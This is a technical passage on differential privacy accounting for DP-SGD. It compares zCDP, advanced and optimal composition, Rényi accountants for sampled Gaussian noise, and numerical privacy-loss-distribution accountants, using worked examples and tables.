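Lowering δ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ in the running example raises the exact total from 4.38 to 6.55. The tighter zCDP conversion then gives 6.84 and the simple one 7.29, so their excess over the exact total roughly halves, to 4% and 11%. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for a fixed ε, the least Gaussian noise for a release of sensitivity 1 approaches √(2 ln(1/δ))/ε as δ shrinks. The noise that the simple conversion requires has the same limit, so the relative excess from using zCDP slowly approaches zero.

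The pair-based totals move the other way. The optimal composition total rises from 28.6 to about 56, or from 6.5 to 8.6 times the exact total. These methods allow for unlikely losses twice, so the smaller δ raises their totals twice. Within each step alone, k rises from 4.6 to 6.6. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the refined advanced formula with an even split gives 66.9, which is worse than the 64.7 from simple addition.

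### From one step to ten thousand

Setting σ = √T keeps μ at 1, so the exact and zCDP totals do not change with the number of steps T. With a single step, the order of the methods reverses. The pair comes directly from the exact profile, so the pair-based total is 4.38, below zCDP's 4.73 or 5.30. The information that an (ε, δ) pair discards matters only when the pair is composed with something else.

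This advantage disappears at two steps, where σ = 1.41 and the basic total is about 6.1, above both zCDP conversions. At ten steps, the basic and optimal totals are both 13.7, because the losses can cancel only a little over so few steps. Beyond ten steps, the basic total grows slightly faster than √T and reaches 489 at 10,000 steps. At 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps, the refined advanced total is 33.4, 35.3 and 37.4, and the optimal total is 28.6, 31.9 and 34.0.

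The slow growth at the end comes from dividing δ among more steps. Each step's δ0 shrinks, so k rises from 4.6 at 100 steps to 5.0 at 10,000. Splitting the same privacy loss into smaller steps therefore never brings the pair-based totals down to the exact one. The totals keep rising because their deviation part grows roughly as the square root of ln T and their mean part roughly as ln T.

### How much noise each method demands

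For an engineer who has to certify ε = 4.38 over 100 steps, these gaps are differences in how much noise must be added. The table gives the smallest noise multiplier that meets this target under each method at δ = 10⁻⁵. It also gives the number of steps that each method allows if the multiplier stays at 10.

| Method | Required σ | Length of the noise in the averaged gradient | Steps allowed at σ = 10 |
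|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 10 | 0.20C | 100 |
| Tighter zCDP | 10.7 | 0.21C | 87 |
| Simple zCDP | 11.9 | 0.24C | 70 |
| Optimal composition | 43 | 0.87C | 10 |
| Refined advanced composition | 52 | 1.03C | 10 |
| Basic composition | 90 | 1.8C | 10 |

Optimal composition requires about 4.3 times as much noise as the exact calculation because its total resembles that of a run with μ multiplied by k, which is about 4.3 at this noise level. The engineer has to multiply σ by the same k to bring μ back to 1. At σ = 10, all the pair-based methods allow ten steps. An eleventh step would bring the total to 4.39, even with the optimal theorem.

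In 2019, Zhao and colleagues compared noise levels for a single release and showed that the simple zCDP conversion always requires more noise than formulas of theirs that need no numerical search. For this target, their formula that uses only elementary functions is equivalent to σ = 11.3 per step. They added that a better conversion from Rényi bounds could change the comparison, but they had not found one. The tighter conversion, published the following year, gives σ = 10.7 here, which is less noise than that formula requires.

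The third column shows the effect on training. *When to Spend Privacy* (Biccari and Song, 2026) bounds the sensitivity of the averaged clipped gradient by 2C/b for a batch of b examples under the replace convention. Under the add/remove convention, with all n examples in every step, the sensitivity is C/n, so the noise in each coordinate of the average has standard deviation σC/n. For a model with d parameters, the noise vector has length about σC√d/n.

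The column assumes 50,000 examples and a million parameters. No averaged clipped gradient can be longer than C, and most are shorter because the examples' gradients point in different directions. With the exact calculation, the noise is a fifth as long as C. With optimal composition it is nearly as long as C, and with basic composition it is almost twice as long. The noise points in a random direction each time, so some of it averages out over the 100 steps, but the ratio between the methods stays the same. The engineer would need about 4.3 times as many examples to cancel the extra noise from optimal composition.

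Biccari and Song measure the damage from noise by the expected squared distance between the final parameters and those the same run would reach without noise. If the gradient changes linearly with the parameters, this distance is proportional to σ², so it is 1.4 times the exact method's value with simple zCDP, about 19 times with optimal composition and 81 times with basic composition. They also prove that every schedule of noise levels that is locally best for this distance uses the whole certified ρ, so any ρ that a loose conversion leaves unused increases the distance. The run could use ρ = 0.5, but the simple conversion leaves 30% of that unused, and optimal composition leaves 95%. Biccari and Song point out that the distance is only a stand-in for accuracy, since a model can move far from its noiseless parameters and still predict well.

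### When the steps are not all Gaussian

Many private pipelines mix Gaussian noise with other mechanisms, so the exact Gaussian formula doesn't cover the whole run. In *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for AIM, a leading algorithm for generating artificial tables that resemble a private one. In each round, AIM uses the exponential mechanism to select a group of columns that its current model describes badly, then measures the counts for those columns with Gaussian noise. The results of earlier rounds determine how much budget the next round gets.

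When privacy parameters depend on earlier outputs, adding up full privacy loss distributions generally does not give a valid bound, but adding the ρ values or the squares of the μ values does. AIM originally tracked ρ, which suits the exponential mechanism but loses precision on the Gaussian measurements at the final conversion. Ganev and colleagues derived the smallest μ that holds for every mechanism whose privacy loss has the same limit on its range as the exponential mechanism's. They used it to build AIM-GDP, which tracks μ instead.

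For weak selections, their formula gives a squared μ of about πρ instead of the Gaussian 2ρ, so each selection counts for 57% more when the accountant tracks μ. Tracking μ gives the smaller total only if it reduces the contribution of the Gaussian steps by more than it increases that of the selections.

Ganev and colleagues tested this by composing between 1 and 100 pairs, each with one Gaussian and one exponential mechanism. They fixed each pair's budget at ρ = 0.01 and varied the Gaussian share from 10% to 99%. They converted the total μ and the total ρ to ε at δ = 10⁻⁵, using the tighter conversion for zCDP. Tracking μ gave a smaller ε when most of the budget went to the Gaussian mechanisms. AIM's default share is 90%, and for 100 pairs at that share the formulas give ε ≈ 6.79 with μ and 7.08 with ρ, a difference of 4%. By the same calculation, the difference disappears when the Gaussian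 share falls to roughly 77%.

The gain in the synthetic data was of similar size. On four standard datasets, with ε between 0.5 and 5 and five runs per setting, AIM-GDP reduced the error in the column statistics by 3% on average. The reduction was a little over 2% when the pipeline also had to prepare the raw columns privately. These improvements are small, but they require no change in the privacy guarantee and almost no extra running time. Ganev and colleagues also ran AIM-GDP 10,000 times on two neighbouring datasets chosen to be easy to tell apart. Their attacks showed that μ was at least 0.50, while the proven limit was 0.53, which suggests that little slack remains.

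Setting the noise without going through an (ε, δ) pair gave a much larger gain. Ganev and colleagues chose a limit on the attacker's advantage, which is the largest gap between detection rate and false-positive rate, and solved for the μ that meets it. On the Adult census dataset, this improved utility by 51% compared with reaching the same limit through (ε, δ).

Tracking μ does not help when selections use most of the budget, as they can when an analyst queries a database interactively. In pipelines that fix every privacy parameter in advance, tracking the full loss distribution gave an ε 5.6% lower than the zCDP-based baseline for 64 exponential mechanisms used to prepare numerical columns. But Ganev and colleagues found that, even in these pipelines, zCDP can give the smaller ε for long sequences made up only of exponential mechanisms.

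No single exponential mechanism is the worst case at every ε, so the distribution that covers every mechanism whose losses lie in an interval of width ν has to extend from −ν to ν. For small ν, its variance is about ν²/3, while the zCDP bound corresponds to a normal loss with variance ν²/4. Over a few steps, this distribution describes the loss better than the normal does because it cannot exceed ν, but over many steps its larger variance outweighs that advantage.

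## Rényi accounting for minibatch training

Training on small random batches improves privacy, but how much of the improvement appears in the total depends on the accounting method. A new calculation uses the settings from Abadi and colleagues' 2016 comparison: 10,000 steps, a noise multiplier of 4, and batches that include each example independently with probability p = 0.01. At δ = 10⁻⁵, simple zCDP gives ε ≈ 432, refined advanced composition gives about 14.3, and Rényi accounting gives 1.04.

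### Why sampling improves privacy

On average, one person's example is in 100 of the 10,000 batches. If an attacker knew which 100, the other steps would reveal nothing about that person, and the run would be as private as 100 unsampled steps with σ = 4, which gives μ = 2.5 and ε ≈ 13.2. The actual ε is far lower because the attacker doesn't know which batches contain the example, so an output that seems to reflect it might be due to noise in a batch without it.

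This uncertainty is visible in the privacy loss of one step. As before, let y be the component of the noisy sum along the person's gradient, with mean 1 if the example is in the batch and 0 otherwise. Let r = e^((2y−1)/(2σ²)) be the ratio of those two densities. Without sampling, the loss is ln r. With sampling, it is

ln(1 − p + p·r).

For y = 4, one standard deviation above zero, the unsampled loss is 0.219 and the sampled loss is 0.0024, about 90 times smaller. Ordinary losses shrink roughly in proportion to p, so their mean and variance shrink roughly in proportion to p².

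The examples have to enter the batch independently, or nearly so. Steinke gives the counterexample of a batch that contains the whole dataset with probability p and is otherwise empty. Each person is included with probability p, but an attacker who sees that the batch was not empty knows that it contained everyone in the dataset, so this kind of sampling gives no meaningful improvement in privacy.

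### The rule for (ε0, δ0) pairs

The simplest sampling theorem starts from a step that satisfies (ε0, δ0)-differential privacy when it runs on a whole batch. With sampling, the step satisfies (ε0′, δ0′)-differential privacy, where

ε0′ = ln(1 + p(e^ε0 − 1)) and δ0′ = pδ0.

The proof is short under the add/remove convention. Let P be the distribution of the output when the person's example is in the batch, and Q the distribution when it is not. If the dataset contains the person, the output follows P with probability p and Q otherwise. If it doesn't, the output always follows Q. For any set of outputs S,

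pP(S) + (1 − p)Q(S) ≤ p(e^ε0 · Q(S) + δ0) + (1 − p)Q(S) = (1 + p(e^ε0 − 1)) · Q(S) + pδ0.

Steinke proves the same bound with the two datasets swapped.

For small ε0, the new parameter is close to pε0, so sampling 1% of the data divides ε0 by almost 100. For large ε0, it is close to ε0 − ln(1/p), which is a much smaller improvement. With p = 0.01, ε0 = 0.1 becomes 0.00105, while ε0 = 10 becomes 5.4.

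The rule is tight for a single Gaussian step. If (ε0, δ0) is on the exact profile and S consists of the outputs whose unsampled loss exceeds ε0, the inequality above becomes an equality. An analyst loses precision later, when composing the pairs.

In the 10,000-step run, splitting δ evenly between the steps and the tail of the total privacy loss gives each step δ0 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ before sampling. The exact privacy profile then gives ε0 ≈ 1.216, which sampling reduces to ε0′ ≈ 0.0235. Refined advanced composition gives a total ε of 14.3, the sum of a mean term of 2.75 and a deviation term of 11.59. Optimal composition of the same per-step (ε, δ) pairs gives about 12.6.

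As in the unsampled run, these totals count the same tail twice. The true standard deviation of one step's privacy loss is about 0.0025, and ε0′ is already nine times that. Advanced composition then multiplies ε0′ by another √(2 ln(1/δ′)), or 4.9. Steinke shows that this method gives an ε of order p√T · ln(T/δ)/σ, while bounding the tail only once gives p√(T ln(1/δ))/σ.

### The divergence of a sampled Gaussian step

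To bound the tail only once, an analysis needs the Rényi divergence of the sampled step. Mironov, Talwar and Zhang (2019), in *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism*, first reduce the problem to one dimension. Everyone else's examples are also sampled at random, but the divergence is at most its value for the worst fixed choice of those examples. With that choice fixed, only the component along the gradient of the person whose privacy is being analyzed matters. The problem is then to compare a normal distribution with mean 0 to a mixture of two normal distributions, one with mean 1 and weight p and the other with mean 0 and weight 1 − p, all with standard deviation σ.

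The divergence depends on which distribution comes first. Mironov and colleagues prove that putting the mixture first gives the larger value at every order, so an accountant needs to compute only that value and can skip the harder calculation, which has the mixture in the denominator.

For a whole-number order α, the calculation requires the average of (1 − p + p·r)^α when y has mean 0. Expanding the power gives α + 1 terms, and the average of r^k is e^(k(k−1)/(2σ²)). The result is

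D_α = (1/(α − 1)) · ln Σₖ C(α, k) · (1 − p)^(α−k) · p^k · e^(k(k−1)/(2σ²)),

where k runs from 0 to α.

At order 2, with p = 0.01 and σ = 4, the sum has three terms:

0.9801 + 0.0198 + 0.0001 × e^(1/16) = 1.00000645.

Its logarithm, about 6.4 × 10⁻⁶, is the divergence. Without sampling, the divergence at order 2 would be 2/(2 × 4²) = 0.0625, nearly 10,000 times larger. This matches the expected scaling of the divergence with p².

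### Why zCDP gains nothing from sampling

The reduction does not continue at high orders:

| Order α | Without sampling | With sampling | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0625 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 9,700 |
| 20 | 0.625 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 9,600 |
| 100 | 3.13 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 9,100 |
| 150 | 4.69 | 0.061 | 77 |
| 200 | 6.25 | 1.62 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 31.3 | 26.6 | 1.2 |

The abrupt change comes from the last term of the sum, p^α · e^(α(α−1)/(2σ²)). The factor p^α makes this term negligible at low orders, but the exponent of e grows with the square of α. The term exceeds 1 once α − 1 is above 2σ² ln(1/p), about 147 here. At much higher orders, sampling only subtracts about ln(1/p), or 4.6, from the divergence. Steinke describes this as a change from a multiplicative to an additive improvement, and proves that no analysis can avoid it.

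A ρ-zCDP guarantee requires D_α ≤ ρα at every order. As α grows, subtracting 4.6 matters less and less, and D_α/α approaches its unsampled value of 1/(2σ²) = 0.03125. The smallest valid ρ is therefore the same with and without sampling. Over 10,000 steps the total is ρ = 312.5, and the simple conversion gives

312.5 + 2√(312.5 × ln(10⁵)) ≈ 432.

Strictly speaking, the sampled Gaussian mechanism satisfies the definition of zCDP, but only with the same ρ as the unsampled mechanism. Mironov and colleagues write that it does not satisfy zCDP.

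This total comes from outputs too unlikely to matter in practice. At order 150, the divergence depends mainly on outputs near y = 150, about 37 standard deviations from the mean. Their probability is below 10⁻³⁰⁰, far smaller than the target δ of 10⁻⁵.

One repair, introduced by Bun, Dwork and colleagues (2018) in *Composable and Versatile Privacy via Truncated CDP*, is to require D_α ≤ ρα only for orders below a cutoff ω. The ρ values still add across steps, and the definition also benefits from sampling. In the 10,000-step run, a cutoff of 100 allows ρ ≈ 3.45 × 10⁻⁶ per step, about 9,000 times smaller than under zCDP. The total is ρ ≈ 0.0345, and the tighter conversion gives ε ≈ 1.07. Almost all of the loss under zCDP therefore came from requiring the same linear bound at every order.

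### How a Rényi accountant works

*Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) defines privacy as a bound on the Rényi divergence at a single order. A mechanism satisfies (α, ε)-RDP if D_α is at most ε for all neighbouring datasets. An accountant usually records such a bound at many orders, so it keeps a curve instead of one number. The curve need not be linear in α, unlike the bound in zero-concentrated differential privacy.

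At any fixed order, the Rényi bounds of successive steps add, even when later steps depend on earlier outputs. The proof is the one for zCDP, applied one order at a time. Bounds at different orders can't be added directly. To combine a bound at order 10 with one at order 20, an analyst has to treat both as bounds at order 10, which is valid because Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises.

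For DP-SGD, the whole procedure is:

1. Choose a list of orders.
2. Compute the divergence of one sampled Gaussian step at each order.
3. Multiply each value by the number of steps. If the noise or the sampling rate changes according to a fixed schedule, add the values for the different phases instead.
4. Convert each total to an ε at the target δ, using the one-order conversions behind the two zCDP formulas.
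5. Report the smallest ε.

Six of the orders show how the best one emerges for the 10,000-step run:

| Order α | Divergence over 10,000 steps | ε, simple conversion | ε, tighter conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.064 | 11.6 | 10.2 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 1.60 | 1.24 |
| 17 | 0.55 | 1.27 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 1.26 | 1.05 |
| 40 | 1.32 | 1.62 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 3.45 | 3.57 | 3.51 |

Every ε in the table is a valid guarantee. With the simple conversion, ε is the total divergence plus ln(1/δ)/(α − 1). At low orders the divergence is small, but the added term is large because low orders only weakly limit rare, large losses. As the order rises, the divergence grows and the added term shrinks almost to zero. ε is smallest at order 20 with the simple conversion, where it is 0.653 + 0.606 ≈ 1.26, and at order 17 with the tighter conversion.

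Mironov also shows how to interpret a Rényi bound without converting it to (ε, δ). If an event has probability q under one dataset, its probability under a neighbouring dataset is at most (e^(D_α) · q)^((α−1)/α). When q is 0.1%, the run's divergence of 0.55 at order 17 gives a limit of 0.25%, compared with 0.28% from the converted pair (1.04, 10⁻⁵).

Sampling reduces computation, but it doesn't give better privacy than using the whole dataset with the same noise in the average gradient. A batch has about 0.01n of the n examples, so σ = 4 in the batch sum produces the same noise in the average as σ = 400 in a sum over all n. A full-batch run of 10,000 steps at σ = 400 has μ = 0.25, and the tighter zCDP conversion gives ε ≈ 1.01. The sampled run has an ε of 1.04 and computes only about a hundredth as many gradients. Its average gradient also varies with the choice of batch, which is the usual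 drawback of minibatch training.

### Choosing the list of orders

An unsuitable list of orders never invalidates the guarantee, but it can make the reported ε unnecessarily large. The best order depends on the whole run. Abadi and colleagues found that orders up to 33 were enough for their settings, and the best orders in the table are well within that range.

A shorter run needs higher orders to get a tight bound. After only 100 steps with the same noise and sampling rate, the tighter conversion gives ε ≈ 0.23 at order 33 and 0.094 at order 100. Little divergence accumulates in so few steps, so raising the order adds only slightly to it and reduces the δ-dependent term in the conversion by more.

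A run with weak privacy needs low orders, possibly below 2. Without sampling, the best order for a run with a total ρ of 50 is about 1.48, where the simple conversion gives ε ≈ 98. An accountant restricted to whole-number orders would have to use order 2, which gives ε ≈ 111.5.

The finite sum above doesn't apply to fractional orders, because expanding a fractional power produces an infinite series. Mironov and colleagues split the calculation at the output where the two parts of the mixture are equally likely, which is y ≈ 74 in this run. They use a different convergent series on each side and add terms until the result settles. The value at the next whole order is a simpler upper bound, but using it cannot improve on the result from whole orders alone.

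### From the moments accountant to an exact calculation

Abadi and colleagues introduced the first version of this method in 2016 as the "moments accountant". It tracked the logarithm of the average of e^(λZ), where Z is the privacy loss, for a range of positive integers λ. This quantity equals (α − 1) · D_α with α = λ + 1, so the moments accountant was Rényi accounting under another name. Abadi and colleagues computed the averages by numerical integration, added their logarithms over the steps, and used the simple conversion.

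The paper's comparison also covered a run four times as long. An epoch is the number of steps needed to process, on average, as many examples as the dataset contains, which is 100 steps here.

| Length of run | Strong composition | Moments accountant |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs (10,000 steps) | 9.34 | 1.26 |
| 400 epochs (40,000 steps) | 24.22 | 2.55 |

"Strong composition" is another name for advanced composition. The figure of 9.34 is surprisingly low, because even optimal composition of the steps' (ε, δ) pairs can't give less than about 11.5, however δ is divided. The paper probably approximated the ε of a sampled step, which it describes as of order pε0. Using exactly pε0, with the classical noise formula and the original composition theorem, reproduces both published figures to within about 0.2%. But the classical formula gives ε0 ≈ 1.46 for each step, which is too large for that approximation.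 The sampling rule gives a sampled step an ε of 0.032, while pε0 is only 0.015. The 14.3 from refined advanced composition is therefore a fairer comparison with 1.26, and the moments accountant's advantage was larger than the paper reported.

The better accounting made it possible to train useful models with privacy budgets that had previously seemed too small. In the same paper, a network that recognises handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy at ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, compared with 98.3% without privacy.

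Mironov turned the accounting device into a privacy definition the following year. One motivation was that advanced composition becomes unwieldy when an analyst applies it repeatedly, because each application offers a choice of many (ε, δ) pairs and the choices multiply. With Rényi bounds at a fixed order, each new release adds its bound to the total.

The 2019 paper by Mironov and colleagues then proved that only one of the two directions of the Rényi divergence matters for the sampled Gaussian mechanism. It also gave a stable way to calculate the divergence at any order and a better closed-form bound. Steinke notes that libraries such as TensorFlow Privacy analyse private deep learning in this way.

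The closed-form bound D_α ≤ 2p²α/σ² requires p ≤ 0.2, σ ≥ 4, and α below a limit that depends on p and σ. In the 10,000-step run, the bound applies up to order 14, and the tighter conversion then gives ε ≈ 2.2. This is about twice the result of the exact sum, because the bound is nearly four times the true divergence at these orders. The formula helps show how ε depends on the settings, but the exact sum is better for calculating a total.

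### What a Rényi curve cannot recover

Rényi accounting can still be loose, especially for a few sampled steps. For a single step with p = 0.01 and σ = 4, the sampling rule for (ε, δ) pairs gives the exact ε at δ = 10⁻⁵, about 0.0080. The Rényi accountant gives about 0.038 even with the tighter conversion, nearly five times as much. Higher orders would reduce the allowance for the tail, but the divergence rises abruptly just above order 147.

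Part of this kind of loss is unavoidable for anyone who knows only the Rényi curve. Riess and colleagues proved this in 2026 by finding the best possible conversion from the whole curve to a trade-off function, which describes the lowest error rates an attacker can achieve.

Their conversion checks one pair of error rates at a time. Suppose a test for someone's presence answers "yes" 60% of the time when that person is in the dataset (the detection rate) and 10% of the time when they are not (the false-positive rate). Post-processing cannot increase Rényi divergence, so if the divergence between these two yes-or-no distributions exceeds the curve at any order, in either direction, no such test exists. The conversion rules out every pair that fails this check and keeps the rest.

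No valid conversion can rule out more pairs of error rates. For any pair that passes at every order, a mechanism that answers yes or no with those probabilities satisfies the whole Rényi curve, and an attacker who sees its answer achieves exactly those error rates. Zhu, Dong and Wang had conjectured in 2022 that this conversion was optimal.

The best conversion also uses orders between 0.5 and 1, which the usual definition of RDP leaves out. Riess and colleagues note that omitting them gives a looser result, even for Gaussian noise. Orders below 0.5 are unnecessary because higher orders impose the same constraints with the two datasets swapped.

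Riess and colleagues illustrate the remaining gap with a Gaussian mechanism that has σ = 1. This is exactly as private as the earlier 100-step run without sampling, so its true trade-off function is known:

| Attacker's limit | Exact | Best conversion from the Rényi curve |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate at 10% false positives | 39% | 48% |
| Lowest equal error rate | 31% | 26% |

The conversion is looser because it must also hold for yes-or-no mechanisms that satisfy the same curve and are easier to attack than Gaussian noise. It does recover the exact trade-off function for symmetric randomised response.

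The result applies to inferences from the curve alone, so it does not limit what an analyst can prove about a run whose noise and sampling are known. Riess and colleagues still regard RDP as indispensable for tasks where it is often the only practical tool, such as tracking a separate privacy loss for each person and accounting for the private choice of training settings.

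## Accountants that track the whole privacy loss distribution

A numerical accountant computes the distribution of the total privacy loss directly, so it keeps the information that Rényi accounting loses by reducing each step to a Rényi curve. For the 10,000-step run with p = 0.01 and σ = 4, the calculation gives ε ≈ 0.947 at δ = 10⁻⁵, compared with 1.04 from Rényi accounting. An engineer who only needs to certify ε = 1.04 could therefore lower the noise multiplier from 4 to about 3.7.

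The method resembles optimal composition, where each step's loss has only two finite values and a computer can list every possible total. The loss of a sampled Gaussian step varies continuously, so the accountant first rounds it to a fine grid.

### The pair of distributions for one step

The calculation starts from two output distributions for a single step. Zhu, Dong and Wang (2022) point out in *Optimal Accounting of Differential Privacy via Characteristic Function* that early versions of the method left analysts to find the worst pair of neighbouring datasets. A single worst pair may not exist, because the pair that requires the largest δ may differ between low and high ε.

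Zhu and colleagues therefore gave a precise definition of a dominating pair, which need not come from any actual datasets. Let P′ and Q′ be a step's output distributions on two neighbouring datasets. The pair (P, Q) dominates the step if, for every such P′ and Q′ and every number γ ≥ 0,

max over S of [P′(S) − γ · Q′(S)] ≤ max over S of [P(S) − γ · Q(S)].

With γ = e^ε, the left side is the smallest valid δ for that pair of datasets. The condition must also hold for γ below 1, even though nobody publishes the corresponding negative ε, because a negative loss at one step partly cancels a positive loss at another. Zhu and colleagues proved that every mechanism has a dominating pair that meets the condition with equality at every γ. They also proved that independent draws from the steps' dominating pairs dominate the whole run, even when the steps are adaptive.

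When each example enters the batch independently, which researchers call Poisson sampling, a Gaussian step needs two dominating pairs:

- **Removing a record:** P is the mixture used in Rényi accounting, which covers the cases with and without the person's example in the batch. Q is the normal distribution for a step without it.
- **Adding a record:** P and Q change places.

### From one step to 10,000

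For each pair, the accountant proceeds as follows:

1. Find the probability that one step's loss is at most t. In the removal case, this happens when the output y is at most σ² · ln((e^t − 1 + p)/p) + 1/2, so the probability follows from Φ.
2. Lay a grid of losses with spacing h between −L and L, and give each grid point the probability of the losses nearest to it.
3. Compute the distribution of the sum of T such losses.
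4. For any ε, average max(0, 1 − e^(ε−z)) over the grid points z to get δ(ε).

The third item takes the most computation. The probability that two losses add up to z is a sum over all the ways to split z between them, an operation called convolution. Repeating it for thousands of steps would be slow. A Fourier transform turns convolution into multiplication, so the accountant transforms the one-step distribution, raises each value to the power T, and transforms back. Antti Koskela, Joonas Jälkö and Antti Honkela proposed this shortcut in 2020, using the fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm whose running time is nearly proportional to the number of grid points. If the noise level changes between phases, the accountant multiplies the transforms of the phases.

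### Grid errors and guaranteed bounds

Rounding to the grid introduces an error at every step. Always rounding losses up gives an upper bound on δ, but the errors then all have the same sign and accumulate. With a grid spacing of 3.1 × 10⁻⁵, the average error is half the spacing, which adds about 0.15 to the total loss over 10,000 steps. The run's ε would rise from 0.947 to about 1.10, which is worse than the Rényi result.

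Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2024), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, round to the nearest grid point instead and then shift the whole grid slightly, so that the rounded loss has the same mean as the real one. The rounding errors then average zero and partly cancel, so their sum grows with √T instead of T. To keep the error in ε below ε_err, apart from an error in δ of at most δ_err, the spacing can be

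h = ε_err / √((T/2) · ln(12/δ_err)).

For the 10,000-step run, ε_err = 0.01 and δ_err = 10⁻⁸ give a grid spacing of 3.1 × 10⁻⁵. The standard deviation of one step's privacy loss is about 0.0025, or about 80 grid cells.

A second error comes from cutting off the grid at −L and L. The fast Fourier transform treats the grid as a circle, so a total loss just above L reappears near −L, where it no longer counts towards δ. L therefore has to be large enough that such losses are extremely unlikely. Gopi and colleagues suggest using a Rényi accountant's upper bound to choose L. In this run L ≈ 3.4 is enough, so the grid has about 220,000 points, which a laptop can handle easily.

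If δ̃ is the computed curve, the true one satisfies

δ̃(ε + ε_err) − δ_err ≤ δ(ε) ≤ δ̃(ε − ε_err) + δ_err.

The upper bound is a valid privacy guarantee, and the lower bound limits how far any analysis of the same pair could reduce it. Gopi and colleagues checked their program on runs without sampling, where the exact Gaussian formula applies, and the true curve lay between the two bounds.

The bounds stop being useful at extremely small δ. The upper bound includes δ_err, so it cannot certify a δ smaller than δ_err. The limited precision of ordinary computer arithmetic also restricts how small δ can be. The program by Gopi and colleagues accepts only δ above 10⁻¹⁰, and in their tests the bounds became meaningless below about 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

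*Connect the Dots* (Doroshenko, Ghazi and colleagues, 2022) rounds differently, by computing the exact δ of one step at every grid point and joining these values with straight lines, with δ treated as a function of e^ε. The true curve is convex, so the lines never fall below it. The lines are the privacy curve of a loss that takes only grid values, which the Fourier transform can compose. No other upper bound with the same grid is tighter, because any such bound must also be straight between grid points and can't be lower at the points. In the experiments, the method reached a similar error with much larger grid spacings. *Connect the Dots* also gives a method for lower bounds and proves that no single lower bound is best.

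### Running time

Coarser grids make the calculation faster. For T identical steps, each with ε around 1/√T, Gopi and colleagues estimate that their own method's running time grows roughly as √T, compared with T^1.5 for Koskela and Honkela's. The improvement comes equally from a grid spacing that shrinks as 1/√T instead of 1/T and a tail bound that keeps L constant instead of letting it grow as √T. Ghazi, Kamath, Kumar and Manurangsi later reduced the growth to a power of ln T by refining the grid as composition proceeds.

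Zhu and colleagues avoid choosing a grid in advance by storing a formula for the characteristic function of the privacy loss Z. This function is the average of e^(isZ), where i is the imaginary unit and s is any real number. Characteristic functions multiply under composition, much as Rényi divergences add. Unlike a Rényi curve, a characteristic function always exists and determines the whole distribution of the loss, so the accountant can recover δ(ε) by numerical integration. For Gaussian noise without sampling, storing and composing the formula takes almost no time or memory. A sampled Gaussian step has no simple formula, so the accountant must approximate the function at each point, which is slower than using the fast Fourier transform.

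Numerical accountants can also cover new versions of DP-SGD. Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, estimate the length of each example's gradient from random projections, which saves memory when training on long texts. An underestimate leaves a gradient longer than C after clipping, so the sensitivity becomes random. They derive a worst-case distribution for this sensitivity and pass it to an accountant based on the one by Gopi and colleagues. The method needs noise multipliers close to those for exact clipping. In experiments with a one-billion-parameter language model, it used up to 40% less memory for the largest linear layer.

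### The central limit approximation

A much simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer for the 10,000-step run. When p is small, the loss of one step, ln(1 + p(r − 1)), is close to p(r − 1). If y has mean 0, r has mean 1 and variance e^(1/σ²) − 1, so the loss has a variance of about p²(e^(1/σ²) − 1). By the central limit theorem, the sum of many such losses is approximately normal, with T times the variance. The average of e^(−Z) must be 1, and for a normal loss this forces the mean to be half the variance. A Gaussian mechanism has exactly such a loss, with

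μ = p√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

Here p√T = 1 and e^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 0.0645, so μ ≈ 0.254, and the exact Gaussian profile gives ε ≈ 0.942. The numerical accountant's value is 0.947:

| Method | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|
| Refined advanced composition | 14.3 |
| Rényi accounting | 1.04 |
| Numerical accountant | 0.947 |
| Central limit approximation | 0.942 |

The smallest figure in this table, ε = 0.942, is not a valid guarantee, because the run's actual δ at that ε is about 7% above the target. In the removal case, the privacy loss of a step can't fall below ln(1 − p) ≈ −0.01 but has no upper limit, so the total still has a slightly heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. This difference vanishes in the theorem's limit, where T grows and p shrinks with p√T held fixed, but the theorem doesn't bound the error for a given run.

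The error can be large when σ is small. Gopi and colleagues show the approximation significantly understating ε for up to 2,000 steps with p = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁷. At 2,000 steps the formula gives μ ≈ 0.087 and ε ≈ 0.39. A simple test proves that this is too low. Consider the event that at least one of the 2,000 outputs exceeds 5, more than six standard deviations above zero. Its probability is about 9.8 × 10⁻⁷ if the person is in the dataset and 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ otherwise. Differential privacy therefore requires

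9.8 × 10⁻⁷ ≤ e^ε × 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁷,

so ε is at least 0.76, almost twice the approximate value. A few rare outputs with large losses decide δ in this run, and the normal approximation describes only the typical ones well.

*Edgeworth Accountant* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) adds corrections for the shape of the loss distribution, starting with its skewness. For the 10,000-step run, correcting for skewness alone raises ε from 0.942 to 0.947. The paper also bounds the remaining error, which turns the approximation into guaranteed upper and lower limits. The method takes the same time for any number of identical steps, but its current limits are tight only for long runs.

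### Adding and removing are separate cases

For a single sampled Gaussian step, removing a record requires a larger δ than adding one at every ε ≥ 0. This alone does not justify composing only the removal case T times, because the worst pair of datasets for one step of a mechanism is not always the worst after several. *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues, 2024) shows that the worst pair can change with sampled Laplace noise, and reports that some popular accountants are built on the assumption that it does not.

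The reason is that the removal pair gives the larger values only for γ ≥ 1. The addition pair gives the larger values for γ < 1, so neither dominates the other. After composition, the values for one step at γ < 1 affect the values for the total at γ ≥ 1.

In the 10,000-step run, adding a record gives a loss of at most −ln(0.99) ≈ 0.01005 per step, so a single step needs no δ for any larger ε. Removing a record always needs some δ. After 10,000 steps, however, ε ≈ 0.937 for adding a record and ε ≈ 0.947 for removing one. Removal is still the worse case, but only by about 1%.

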